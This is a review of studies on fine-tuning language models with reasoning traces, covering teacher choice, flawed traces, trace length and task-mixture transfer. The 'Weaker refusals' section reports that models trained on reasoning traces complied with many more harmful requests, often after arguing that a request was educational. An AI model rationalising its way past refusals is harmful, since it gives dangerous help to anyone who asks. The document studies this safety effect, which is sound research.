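Varied examples can still help. When Kopiczko and colleagues used a strong teacher and quadrupled the number of updates, with more distinct examples at each number of passes, the best share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts rose from 55.0% to 66.6%. A few hundred examples may be enough for a model to learn the format, while further gains need more problems.

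### Small models learned to write at length

Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same mathematics traces for the same number of steps. Each pair of scores gives the results before and after training.

| Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per GPQA response after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7 / 5.0 | 14.3 / 9.4 | 28,200 |
| 4 billion | 11.0 / 30.7 | 14.6 / 37.9 | 18,800 |
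| 8 billion | 12.0 / 47.7 | 37.5 / 48.5 | 14,000 |
| 14 billion | 14.7 / 66.0 | 41.8 / 63.3 | 9,000 |

The smallest model wrote the longest responses and gained nothing on either test. In one number problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it should check them until it reached the token limit. It had learned the wording of verification without actually checking the candidates. Its response length hardly changed after step 80, so there was no sign of a later recovery.

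To see what the small model had failed to learn, the researchers measured how well it and the 14-billion-parameter model predicted the tokens of 11 long training responses. The larger model did better on 89% of the tokens. Words that often mark a change of direction, such as "alternatively", "wait" and "maybe", were prominent among the tokens where its lead was large. But the researchers ranked words by how often these large leads occurred, without adjusting for each word's overall frequency, and these words are common in any long trace.

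The smallest model did better with short solutions. Trained on the same questions without reasoning traces, it scored 27.1 on GPQA and 40.6 on IFEval, compared with 9.4 and 33.7 with traces. Traces raised its MMLU-Pro score from 22.0 to 33.7, although Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative on every test.

However, Moshkov and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model reasoned well after training on millions of solutions, so twenty thousand examples may be too few for a model this small.

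### Why an earlier study found poor transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, had concluded that fine-tuning on mathematics transfers poorly. They used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version on Qwen3-32B's responses with reasoning traces, another on responses without traces, and a third with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

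| Test | Untuned | Fine-tuned, traces | Fine-tuned, no traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Ren and colleagues argue that such results partly reflect too little training. Huan and colleagues trained for about 138 steps, which is one and a half passes over the data at 512 examples per step. In the longer experiment, the IFEval score was still below its starting value at step 160, so stopping near that point would make transfer look worse than it eventually becomes.

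Short training can't explain the full loss, though. By step 80, the model in the longer experiment already scored 58.2 on IFEval and above its starting level in programming. The earlier model finished at 42.3 on IFEval and had lost eight points in programming.

Answer format probably contributed to the 2.3% score on HaluEval. The benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing should give about 50%. A score this low suggests that the grading software found no valid answer in most responses. In Ren and colleagues' tests, training on mathematics traces raised the HaluEval score from 54.7 to 72.8.

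Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

$\Delta R_g$ is the average relative change in score on a group of tests, and $\Delta R_{\text{math}}$ is the same measure for mathematics. Dividing by the gain in mathematics can distort the index. On everyday tasks such as IFEval, the model trained with traces lost 65% of its score on average, and the model trained without them lost 45%. Yet their index values are −41 and −250, respectively, because the second model improved so little in mathematics.

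On the other reasoning tests, RL scores higher than fine-tuning with traces on the published index, 79.6 to 68.6. Recalculating the index from the individual scores gives 84 for RL and 86 for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is no worse by this calculation. ACPBench accounts for nearly all of both figures because the untuned model scored so low on it.

The study's broader survey is harder to dismiss. All nine fine-tuned models had a negative index on everyday tasks. One of them, OpenThinker3-7B, was trained on the 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts3, so too little training is an unlikely cause. But seven of the nine started from instruction-tuned models, while every RL model in the comparison started from a base model, which has less instruction-following skill to lose.

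The case for RL is also unsettled. Ren and colleagues ran RL on their own questions and scored at most 19.7 on AIME, far below their fine-tuned model's 66.0. Huan and colleagues reached 55.7 with RL, so Ren and colleagues' newer run was probably weak. As with Chu and colleagues' single-rule prompts, the result depends heavily on how the researchers set up each method.

### Weaker refusals

The longer training that restored other skills did not restore refusals. Ren and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the final answers. The untuned model fully complied with 20.0% of them. Training on mathematics raised this to 23.3% without traces and 53.7% with traces. Since the two datasets had identical questions and final solutions, the mathematics can't explain the difference. The other two base models showed the same pattern.

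Many of the harmful responses began with a warning, followed by an argument that the request might serve an educational purpose, and then an answer. Ren and colleagues used a list of cue phrases to detect this kind of excuse and found it in 6.3% of the untuned model's responses, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with them. The detector required more than two cue phrases, so long responses were more likely to trigger it.

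The researchers suspect that training on reasoning traces teaches a model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that the model then treats a refusal as another obstacle. Their safety comparison covers only the two mathematics datasets. Testing the Countdown model as well could have helped check this explanation, because its training data contain plenty of search but almost no subject matter.

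These were base models without dedicated safety training, so a model with it might be less affected. But OpenThinker3-7B started from an instruction-tuned model and also became much more likely to comply. Adding safety examples with traces, as in Olmo 3's mixture, is an obvious remedy to try.

### When reasoning models stop reasoning openly

Fine-tuning without traces poses a different risk for a model that already reasons at length. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate trace. They then counted the responses that contained a valid trace, meaning one that was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer. This count does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

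For two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of valid traces on chemistry questions fell to zero, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. The training would have looked successful from accuracy alone. The training loss explains the change, since a model that answers immediately reproduces these training examples better than one that reasons first.

On GSM8K, which was not part of the training data, Qwen3-8B produced a valid trace for only 60% of problems. It solved 98% of the problems with a valid trace and 80% of all problems, so it solved about half of those without one. Skipping the trace may have caused the errors, or the model may have skipped it more often on hard problems.

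When a training example has no reasoning trace, curators can include an empty thinking block or omit the block, and this choice made a large difference. Llama-R1-8B still produced valid traces on 71% of chemistry questions when trained with the empty block, but on none when trained without it. Qwen3-8B was more stable without the block. Each model's default format was often the more harmful one.

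Twist and colleagues tested three remedies. Two keep the empty block in the training text but exclude it from the loss, so training doesn't directly reward the model for producing it. One of these also excludes the prompt from the loss. The third adds traces from a teacher, GPT-5-mini.

All three methods worked well for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B on GSM8K and code, and preserved many of the traces on chemistry questions. Teacher traces gave Qwen3-8B the best chemistry accuracy, 55% compared with 44% to 47% for the other two methods, but gave Nemotron-7B the worst. For Llama-R1-8B, teacher traces kept nearly all responses valid. The loss changes preserved more of this model's traces on GSM8K but lowered its accuracy there.

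None of the remedies solved the problem for Olmo 3. With ordinary fine-tuning and an empty block, the model produced valid traces on 80% of GSM8K problems. Excluding the block from the loss lowered this to 69%, and excluding the prompt as well lowered it to 53%. Using teacher traces lowered it to 22%. Most of the model's incomplete traces on GSM8K ended before the token limit, so allowing longer responses would not have fixed them.

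## Two teachers, the same problems: how reasoning style carries over

A curator who wants long reasoning traces has to choose a teacher model to write them. Guha and colleagues found that the teacher with the higher test scores doesn't always train the better student. A later comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b offers a partial explanation. Both teachers solved the same problems correctly, yet every student did better when trained on gpt-oss's traces, even though gpt-oss's text was harder to predict. R1's traces often introduce ideas without following them up, and students trained on them learned to do the same.

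### The same problems, solved twice

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected about 500,000 hard mathematics problems from public datasets. They had R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve the problems, and kept only traces that reached the correct answer in fewer than 32,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned four base models on each teacher's traces, with the same settings and about the same number of training steps. In each cell, the first score is for the student of R1 and the second is for the student of gpt-oss.

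| Student | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | BeyondAIME | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 / 95.0 | 52.1 / 64.5 | 16.7 / 23.9 | 49.5 / 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.4 / 98.8 | 78.5 / 82.0 | 37.7 / 45.9 | 71.5 / 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.8 / 96.2 | 63.0 / 70.6 | 24.5 / 32.5 | 57.4 / 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.2 / 94.8 | 20.1 / 53.8 | 4.5 / 21.8 | 29.5 / 50.5 |

The three Qwen students gained about five points on average from gpt-oss's traces, almost all of it on the harder tests, while Llama gained 21 points.

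Training for the same number of steps may not mean making the same number of passes through the data. Qwen2.5-7B trained for 1,836 steps of 128 sequences on R1's traces, or 235,000 sequences, less than half the number of problems. The researchers therefore probably packed several traces into each sequence, so the students would have seen the shorter gpt-oss traces more times. Repetition can help a lot in this kind of training. But when Li, Xi and colleagues trained two of the students for up to 4,500 steps, until their scores stopped rising, the gap remained.

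R1's students also write longer answers, so they run out of tokens more often. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens lifted the R1-trained Qwen2.5-7B from 49.5 to 54.9, a gain as large as its original gap with the gpt-oss-trained version. That version also improved and stayed ahead. The gpt-oss-trained versions of the two other students tested with the higher limit stayed ahead too.

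### Why the better data had the higher loss

The training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's traces and around 0.6 on gpt-oss's. At a loss of 0.25, the student typically gave the correct next token a probability of 78%, compared with 55% at a loss of 0.6. Researchers often take a low loss as a sign that the data suit the student, and by that measure R1 would have been the better choice.

The loss on individual tokens varied widely around the average. After training on R1's traces, Qwen3-8B predicted about three quarters of the tokens almost perfectly, with a loss below 0.1. The hard tokens were often words that begin a new step, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in R1's traces and "Thus" and "yields" in gpt-oss's. The average loss on a selection of these words was similar for the two teachers, at 1.53 and 1.78.

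Suppose that hard tokens have a loss of 1.6 and easy ones a loss of 0.1. If a tenth of the tokens are hard, the average is

$$0.1\times1.6+0.9\times0.1=0.25$$

If a third of the tokens are hard, the average loss is 0.6. R1's lower loss can therefore come from a larger share of routine text, even if the student predicts the important steps no better.

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) also found that a lower loss can go with a worse student. They trained web agents (models that operate a browser) on tasks completed by different Gemini models. Data from Gemini 3 Flash gave a lower loss than data from Gemini 3 Pro, but the Flash student completed 24.9% of test tasks, compared with 36.2% for the Pro student. Flash also supplied a third fewer examples, which may account for part of the difference.

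### New ideas and deductions

Li, Xi and colleagues compared how the teachers reason by splitting 100 traces from each into short steps. They used another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label each step as proposing an idea, deducing something from the previous step, checking, or backtracking.

| | R1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per trace | 260 | 113 |
| Steps that propose an idea | 33.3% | 22.5% |
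| Steps that deduce | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Chance that another proposal follows a proposal | 53% | 34% |

R1 makes almost twice as many deductions per trace as gpt-oss, about 161 compared with 84. But it makes more than three times as many proposals, 87 compared with 25, and often moves to the next idea before working out the previous one.

Human labels matched the model's on 92.5% of 200 steps. However, the labelling instructions list "perhaps" and "alternatively" as signs of a new proposal, so a teacher that uses these words more often may appear to branch more than it does.

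The student models reasoned like their teachers. On AIME 2024, the Qwen3-8B trained on R1's traces was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another than the version trained on gpt-oss's traces. In one transcript, the R1-trained model had to find where a parabola meets a rotated copy of itself. It proposed that the point might map to itself, that it might lie 60 degrees from the axis, and that it might be on the axis, but worked out hardly any of these ideas.

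### Deleting steps and filtering traces

If R1's traces contain many unnecessary steps, removing some at random should do little harm. The researchers deleted 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained two of the students. Scores fell clearly with gpt-oss's traces, but with R1's they barely changed, and a few rose. Deleting 20% or 30% of the steps from Qwen3-8B's training data gave the same pattern. This shows that R1's traces are redundant, but the redundancy could come from repeated calculations as well as from abandoned ideas.

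Li, Xi and colleagues tested branching more directly by filtering R1 traces. They measured the share of steps in each trace that contained words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively", then trained on the traces with the lowest or highest shares, keeping the number of training steps the same. The table gives averages over the five tests.

| Traces used | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000-token limit |
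|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4 | 49.5 | 54.9 |
| 90% with the fewest branching words | 58.2 | 51.3 | 58.5 |
| 80% with the fewest | 59.4 | 51.2 | 58.0 |
| 50% with the fewest | 59.6 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| 50% with the most | 56.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

The largest average gain was 3.6 points, for Qwen2.5-7B with the higher output limit. With the ordinary limit, the best filter added about two points for either model, well under half of what switching to gpt-oss's traces added. Branching, at least as measured by this word count, therefore explains only part of the difference between the teachers.

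The two halves of the data make the fairest comparison because they are equal in size. The half with fewer branching words gave scores 2.4 to 5.3 points higher. But the halves contain different problems, so a difference in difficulty or topic could contribute to the gap.

Removing the longest 20% of traces had the opposite effect, lowering the average by 2.9 to 6.5 points, perhaps because it removed many of the hardest problems. A second filter removed the 10% of traces where R1 needed the most steps relative to gpt-oss on the same problem, which raised the average by 1.5 to 3.0 points.

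### An earlier comparison that ended in a tie

Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) compared traces from the same two teachers, R1 and gpt-oss, in *Learning to Reason* and found neither clearly better. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models, Nemotron Nano and Mistral Nemo, on each teacher's traces for 242,000 problems that both teachers had solved. R1's traces averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500. On AIME 2025, Nemotron Nano scored 83.3% with either set, while Mistral Nemo scored 23.3% with R1's traces and 30.0% with gpt-oss's, a difference of two problems. The R1-trained models wrote about four times as many tokens overall as the gpt-oss-trained ones.

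The scoring method could hide a real difference. Shmidman and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

This gives 99.2% for $p=0.45$ and 99.6% for $p=0.50$, so a five-point gap in single attempts almost disappears.

The training setup probably favoured gpt-oss. Each run processed about 11.5 billion tokens, enough for three passes through R1's traces but more than 13 through those from gpt-oss. Even so, the two teachers' students scored similarly.

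Nemotron Nano again had a lower loss on R1's traces. Shmidman and colleagues attribute this to the R1 traces in the model's earlier training. That can't explain the low loss for Llama 3.1, which came out before R1.

### Corrupting the content or the order

In an earlier study, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. They then damaged the traces in different ways and trained a new model on each version. Some changes affected the content of the steps, such as replacing digits with random ones. Others affected how the steps fit together: the researchers shuffled steps, deleted them, or swapped them for steps from other problems.

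The untuned model averaged 54.2 over four mathematics tests, though the published table lists 56.7, which doesn't match the individual scores in that table. Training on the intact traces raised the average to 66.3. In the table below, the smaller amounts are 20% and 50% for the content changes in the first two rows, and 33% and 67% for the changes to the steps.

| Change to the traces | 20% or 33% changed | 50% or 67% changed | All changed |
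|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 64.5 | 64.2 | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 62.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps swapped for others | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Training on traces with 70% of the digits replaced still gave an average score of 62.0, and training only on traces with wrong final answers gave 63.1. Shuffling two thirds of the steps lowered the score by nine points, and swapping the same share lowered it by 14. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content has little effect.

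The conclusion is too strong. Randomising every digit destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics, so content matters once enough of it is wrong. When only a third of the steps were changed, damaging the structure hurt performance no more than some of the mild content changes did. The tests were also small, so differences of a few points are unreliable. For example, removing a fifth of the sentences with words such as "wait" appeared to do more harm than removing all of them.

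Deleting steps also shortens the model's responses, which could lower its scores. Shuffling avoids this problem because models trained on shuffled traces still wrote long responses. However, more than 92% of these responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

If removing sentences with "perhaps" or "alternatively" makes little difference, the words themselves are probably harmless. The branching filter, which relies on these words, more likely works because it finds traces with many undeveloped ideas.

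### Learning from wrong solutions

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) propose another reason why a student can learn from flawed traces: model-written text resembles what the student would write itself. They trained small models on human-written solutions, correct solutions by Gemma-2-27B, and solutions by the same Gemma model that all ended in a wrong answer.

| Student and test | Human solutions | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong |
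|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH500 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming (MBPP) | 40 | 49 | 43 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | none | 36 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | none | 38 | 21 |

Training on wrong solutions beat training on human ones wherever the researchers could compare them. But the human solutions were a weak baseline, since training on them did not improve on the 17% of MATH500 that Gemma-2-2B solved with four examples in its prompt. On Countdown, where one wrong operation misses the target, training on correct solutions gave roughly twice the score of training on wrong ones.

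A wrong final answer often follows mostly sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues found only minor problems in six of ten sampled Gemma solutions with wrong answers, but fundamental flaws in four of ten with correct answers. One problem asked how many ways a student can choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. A flawed solution counted the same three combinations three times and still reached the correct answer, 9. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes similar failures in a model trained only on valid traces for grade-school mathematics. More than half of the model's invalid traces passed every check of format and arithmetic. The gap between correct answers and valid traces widened on problems harder than those in training.

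To test how much error a student model can tolerate, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write completely flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones. As the flawed share rose from zero to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH500 fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. The loss at the start of training stayed between 0.55 and 0.59 across these mixtures, compared with 0.86 for human solutions. Texts can therefore be equally easy for the student to predict but differ greatly in what the student learns from them.

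The researchers also had the larger Gemma rewrite the human solutions in its own words without adding any detail. This raised the MATH500 score from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter student and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter one. The larger student did better with rewritten human solutions than with Gemma's own correct ones, which gave 34%. Yet the rewriting made the text barely more predictable, lowering its perplexity from 4.00 to 3.87. Clearer wording is as plausible an explanation for the gain as closeness to the student.

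### Copying the length of a trace

Student models closely copy the length of their training traces. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, shortened ordinary chains of thought by repeatedly deleting the token whose removal least reduced the probability a model assigned to the remaining reasoning and the answer. This mostly preserved equations and removed pronouns and connecting phrases. A student trained on complete GSM8K solutions wrote 189 tokens per problem, while students trained on versions with 90%, 80% and 70% of the tokens wrote 161, 148 and 134. These students also left out articles and punctuation, as their training traces did. Accuracy declined gradually as the researchers cut more tokens.

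For web agents, training with short reasoning worked much better than training with none. Lù and Reddy trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,322 tasks that Gemini 3 Pro had completed. Before this training, the model completed 31.0% of tasks in WebArena, a set of test websites. Training on the actions alone raised this to 33.6%. Including the reasoning, which averaged about 1,000 characters per action, raised it to 41.5%, so about three quarters of the gain depended on the reasoning.

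Lù and Reddy set the teacher to think briefly, and they suggest that concise reasoning may be easier to learn from. But the teacher also completed more tasks on all six training websites with this setting, so the quality of the examples may matter more than their length.

### Own traces or a stronger model's

If closeness to the student matters, the student's own traces should be hard to beat. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 1,000 of its own traces, many of them shortened to the part that an ordinary instruction-following model needed to solve the problem. The student scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on the HMMT competition, compared with 43.3% and 26.7% when it was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1.

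These numbers are uncertain. Each test has 30 problems, so the AIME difference is two problems. In the main experiment, with 16 attempts per problem, the method scored only 32.7% on HMMT. Every fine-tuned version also scored lower on AIME than the model did before training (73.3%). For a different student with 32 billion parameters, training on traces from another dataset gave higher scores than training on self-generated ones, by 14 points on AIME 2025 and 6.5 on HMMT. Fan and colleagues wanted shorter answers, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

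Results in programming are also mixed. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), traces from a much larger Qwen model raised the share of hard problems Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of 64 attempts from 5.8% to 13.4% when the researchers sampled solutions in the ordinary way. With two methods designed to produce more varied solutions, Qwen3-4B did better with its own traces than with the larger model's, scoring 20.1% against 17.8% with one method and 22.8% against 17.7% with the other. But a larger teacher helped a small Nemotron model with both methods.

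A student's own reasoning traces are familiar to it but may teach it little. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) proposes the Rank-Surprisal Ratio to measure informative alignment, which is how far a trace both suits the student and gives it something to learn.

### Where the two explanations disagree

One explanation for these results is that students learn how to organise their reasoning, so traces with connected steps and few abandoned ideas should help any student. The other is that students learn best from text similar to their own output, in which case the best teacher depends on the student.

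gpt-oss was the better teacher for all four students, and its text was harder to predict than R1's. Even before training, the selected step-opening words had a higher loss in gpt-oss's traces (4.08) than in R1's (3.54). But the gap between the two teachers' results was four times as large for Llama as for the Qwen models, so the effect of a teacher's style also depends on the student.

The paraphrasing result supports the closeness explanation, because scores rose when the wording changed but the steps stayed the same. Shuffling can't distinguish between the explanations, because it both breaks the logic of a trace and makes the next step harder to predict. Li, Cao and colleagues don't report the loss.

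The completely flawed solutions are a problem for both explanations. They were as predictable as the correct ones and were still written as worked solutions, but training on them more than halved the score. Content may have mattered so much here because of the student models' starting ability. Qwen2.5-32B solved 85% of MATH500 before Li, Cao and colleagues trained it, so it mainly had to learn when to check its work and when to try something else. Gemma-2-2B solved 12% without examples and had to learn some of the mathematics from the traces.

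Rewriting R1's traces in two ways would be a more direct test. One version would keep every abandoned idea but use wording more predictable to the student. The other would keep R1's wording but cut the abandoned ideas. If structure matters more than wording, the second version should train the better student, even if its average loss is higher.

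## Eight task types from one body of papers: which help and which interfere

A teacher model can turn the same text into many kinds of training example, such as definitions, quiz questions and critiques. Developers who adapt a model to a specialised field often train on every kind they can generate. To test this practice, Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, generated eight task types from one set of neuroscience papers and measured how training on each type affected the others. In some pairs, one type helped the other but was harmed by it. Critiques of research methods removed most of the benefit that six other types had for multi-hop questions.

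### One corpus, eight kinds of exercise

The corpus consists of 110 papers on motor control and its disorders, all from one research consortium. Siboni and Rostami used the 88 oldest for training and the 22 newest for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini turned passages into eight types of task:

- filling in a blank
- multiple choice with one right answer
- multiple choice with several right answers
- matching terms to definitions
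- writing a definition
- explaining a cause or mechanism
- answering a multi-hop question, which needs two pieces of evidence
- criticising a study's methods

The subject therefore stays nearly constant from one task type to the next, although the passages behind any two types overlap only in part.

Each training run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen types. The researchers then tested the model on a target type they had left out, so the score measures transfer. They trained Qwen3-32B on 94 mixtures and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on the same 94. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B on 951 abstracts about cancer immunotherapy. Smaller experiments on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, along with follow-up tests, brought the total to 751 runs.

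Most of the analysis concerns causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques. Before fine-tuning, the two largest models scored below 22% on each, compared with about 79% on multiple-choice questions with one right answer.

### Adding up the effects

Siboni and Rostami fit a simple additive model to the scores for each target:

$$y_T(M)=\mu_T+\sum_{S} b_{S\to T}\,z_S+\varepsilon$$

Here $y_T(M)$ is the accuracy on target $T$ after training on mixture $M$, and $z_S$ is 1 if source $S$ is in the mixture and 0 otherwise. The effect $b_{S\to T}$ is the change in accuracy, in points, when $S$ is added to the mixture and the total number of examples stays the same. $\mu_T$ is a constant for the target, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The researchers call the set of effects for all source-target pairs the transfer map.

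To choose a mixture, they keep every source with a positive effect. Suppose that the target is writing summaries, $\mu_T$ is 20, and there are four sources with these invented effects:

| Source | Effect when added | Compared with the average source |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +6 | +5 |
| Timelines | +3 | +2 |
| Quizzes | +2 | +1 |
| Translations | −7 | −8 |

Training on all four sources should give 20 + 6 + 3 + 2 − 7 = 24. Dropping the translations should raise this by 7, to 31, because it removes their effect of −7. With 6,000 examples in each mixture, each source supplies 1,500 in the first and 2,000 in the second.

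The last column shows each number minus the average effect of +1. This is the change in score when a source replaces an average one. Siboni and Rostami report most of their results this way.

The model has no terms for combinations of sources, so it can't represent cases where two types help only together. It still explained 77% of the variation in Qwen3-32B's scores on mixtures left out of the fit, and 75% for Mistral. Adding a term for every pair of sources raised these figures to 84% and 85%.

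### Help in one direction, harm in the other

This table gives the effects for five pairs of task types on Qwen3-32B. The last column adds the average source's effect back in, so it estimates the change from adding the source to a mixture.

| Source and target | Compared with the average source | When added |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions → multi-hop questions | +5.3 | +5.1 |
| Multi-hop questions → definitions | −1.2 | −1.9 |
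| Definitions → causal explanations | +2.5 | +4.9 |
| Causal explanations → definitions | −2.3 | −2.9 |
| Causal explanations → critiques | +3.1 | +3.5 |
| Critiques → causal explanations | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| Multi-hop questions → causal explanations | +10.7 | +13.1 |
| Causal explanations → multi-hop questions | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| Critiques → multi-hop questions | −9.7 | −9.9 |
| Multi-hop questions → critiques | −3.9 | −3.5 |

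Training on definitions helps a model answer multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions makes it worse at definitions. Of the 28 pairs of task types, 14 had clearly different effects in the two directions on Qwen3-32B, and 13 did on Mistral. The effects had clearly opposite signs in three pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral.

These counts come from comparing each source with an average source, so a source can look harmful when it is only less useful than the others. For example, critiques and causal explanations are one of the three opposite pairs on Qwen3-32B, but adding critiques barely changes the score for causal explanations.

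Training on critiques harms multi-hop performance much more, and this result doesn't depend on how one counts. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B answered 20% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Training on equal shares of all seven other types raised this to only 22%. The mixture chosen from the transfer map reached 34% using definitions, causal explanations, term matching and fill-in-the-blank exercises. An earlier run with every type except critiques and multi-hop questions had scored 32%, so leaving out critiques accounts for most of the gain. On critiques, equal shares raised the score from 7% to 8%, and the chosen mixture reached 16%.

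The researchers don't know why critiques interfere. A model trained on them may start to answer other open questions in the same style. That explanation would also fit the harm in the opposite direction. Reading the wrong answers would be an easy way to check it.

### Why scores can rise as tasks are added

The argument for training on every available task relies on curves like those in Flan 2022, where scores on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks. Siboni and Rostami prove that such a curve shows only that adding tasks helps on average.

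Take $K$ sources and average the predicted score over every possible mixture of $d$ of them. Each source appears in a fraction $d/K$ of these mixtures, so it contributes $d/K$ times its effect to the average:

$$\bar y(d)=\mu_T+\frac{d}{K}\sum_S b_{S\to T}=\mu_T+d\,\bar b$$

Each extra source therefore raises the average score by $\bar b$, the mean effect of all the sources. In the invented example, $\bar b$ is +1, so the average scores for one, two, three and four sources are 21, 22, 23 and 24. But the full mixture scores seven points below the best three sources and two points below definitions alone.

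Perhaps variety brings a benefit of its own, beyond what each source contributes. To allow for this, add a bonus of $g$ points per source. The number of sources is just the sum of the $z_S$, which gives

$$g\,d+\sum_S b_{S\to T}\,z_S=\sum_S\left(b_{S\to T}+g\right)z_S$$

The two sides predict the same score for every mixture, even though variety helps on the left and has no effect on the right, where every source is $g$ points better. When each source can have its own effect, no number of training runs can distinguish these two explanations. A similar argument applies when pairs or larger groups of sources interact.

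The measured scores depended far more on which sources a mixture included than on how many. On mixtures held out of the fit, the number of sources explained 11% of the variation in scores for Qwen3-32B and under 1% for Mistral. For definitions, scores fell as the mixtures grew.

Qwen3-32B's multi-hop score rose with the number of sources, from 24.7% with one to 32.1% with six, although the average effect of a source was close to zero. The six-source run left out critiques, and much of the apparent benefit of using more sources came from excluding them.

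### Predictions recorded before training

To test the map, Siboni and Rostami recorded the gain they expected from each chosen mixture over a mixture with equal shares of all seven types. They then trained both mixtures three times. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Model and corpus | Target | Types kept | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | Causal explanations | 4 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
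| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | Multi-hop questions | 4 | +9.9 | +11.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | Critiques | 4 | +3.5 | +8.0 |
| Mistral, neuroscience | Causal explanations | 5 | +3.8 | +2.5 |
| Mistral, neuroscience | Multi-hop questions | 3 | +14.9 | +13.8 |
| Mistral, neuroscience | Critiques | 6 | +5.0 | +8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, immunotherapy | Causal explanations | 3 | +1.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, immunotherapy | Multi-hop questions | 5 | +2.7 | +3.1 |

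The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. Both misses were for causal explanations, where equal shares already worked well, and neither loss was large enough to rule out chance. In a ninth case, critiques on the immunotherapy abstracts, the rule kept all seven types, so there was nothing to test. Three of the eight chosen mixtures had appeared in the earlier runs, but removing those runs barely changed the predictions.

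The mixtures chosen with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also worked for training four smaller Qwen3 models. They beat equal shares in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 4.4 points on average. Compared with an average source, critiques lowered multi-hop scores by 9 to 12 points at every model size and on Mistral. A new map takes about 24 training runs, or 22 hours on a single GPU for the largest model.

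Training on each type alone and picking the best one is simpler and did about as well on the target. On the neuroscience papers, the best single type came within 2.4 points of the map's mixture in all six comparisons and beat it in three. However, each comparison used one run, and three of the single-type models failed an automatic check for cut-off, repetitive or very short answers. The single-type models also did worse on the other tasks. Seven short runs may still be enough for a curator who cares about only one task.

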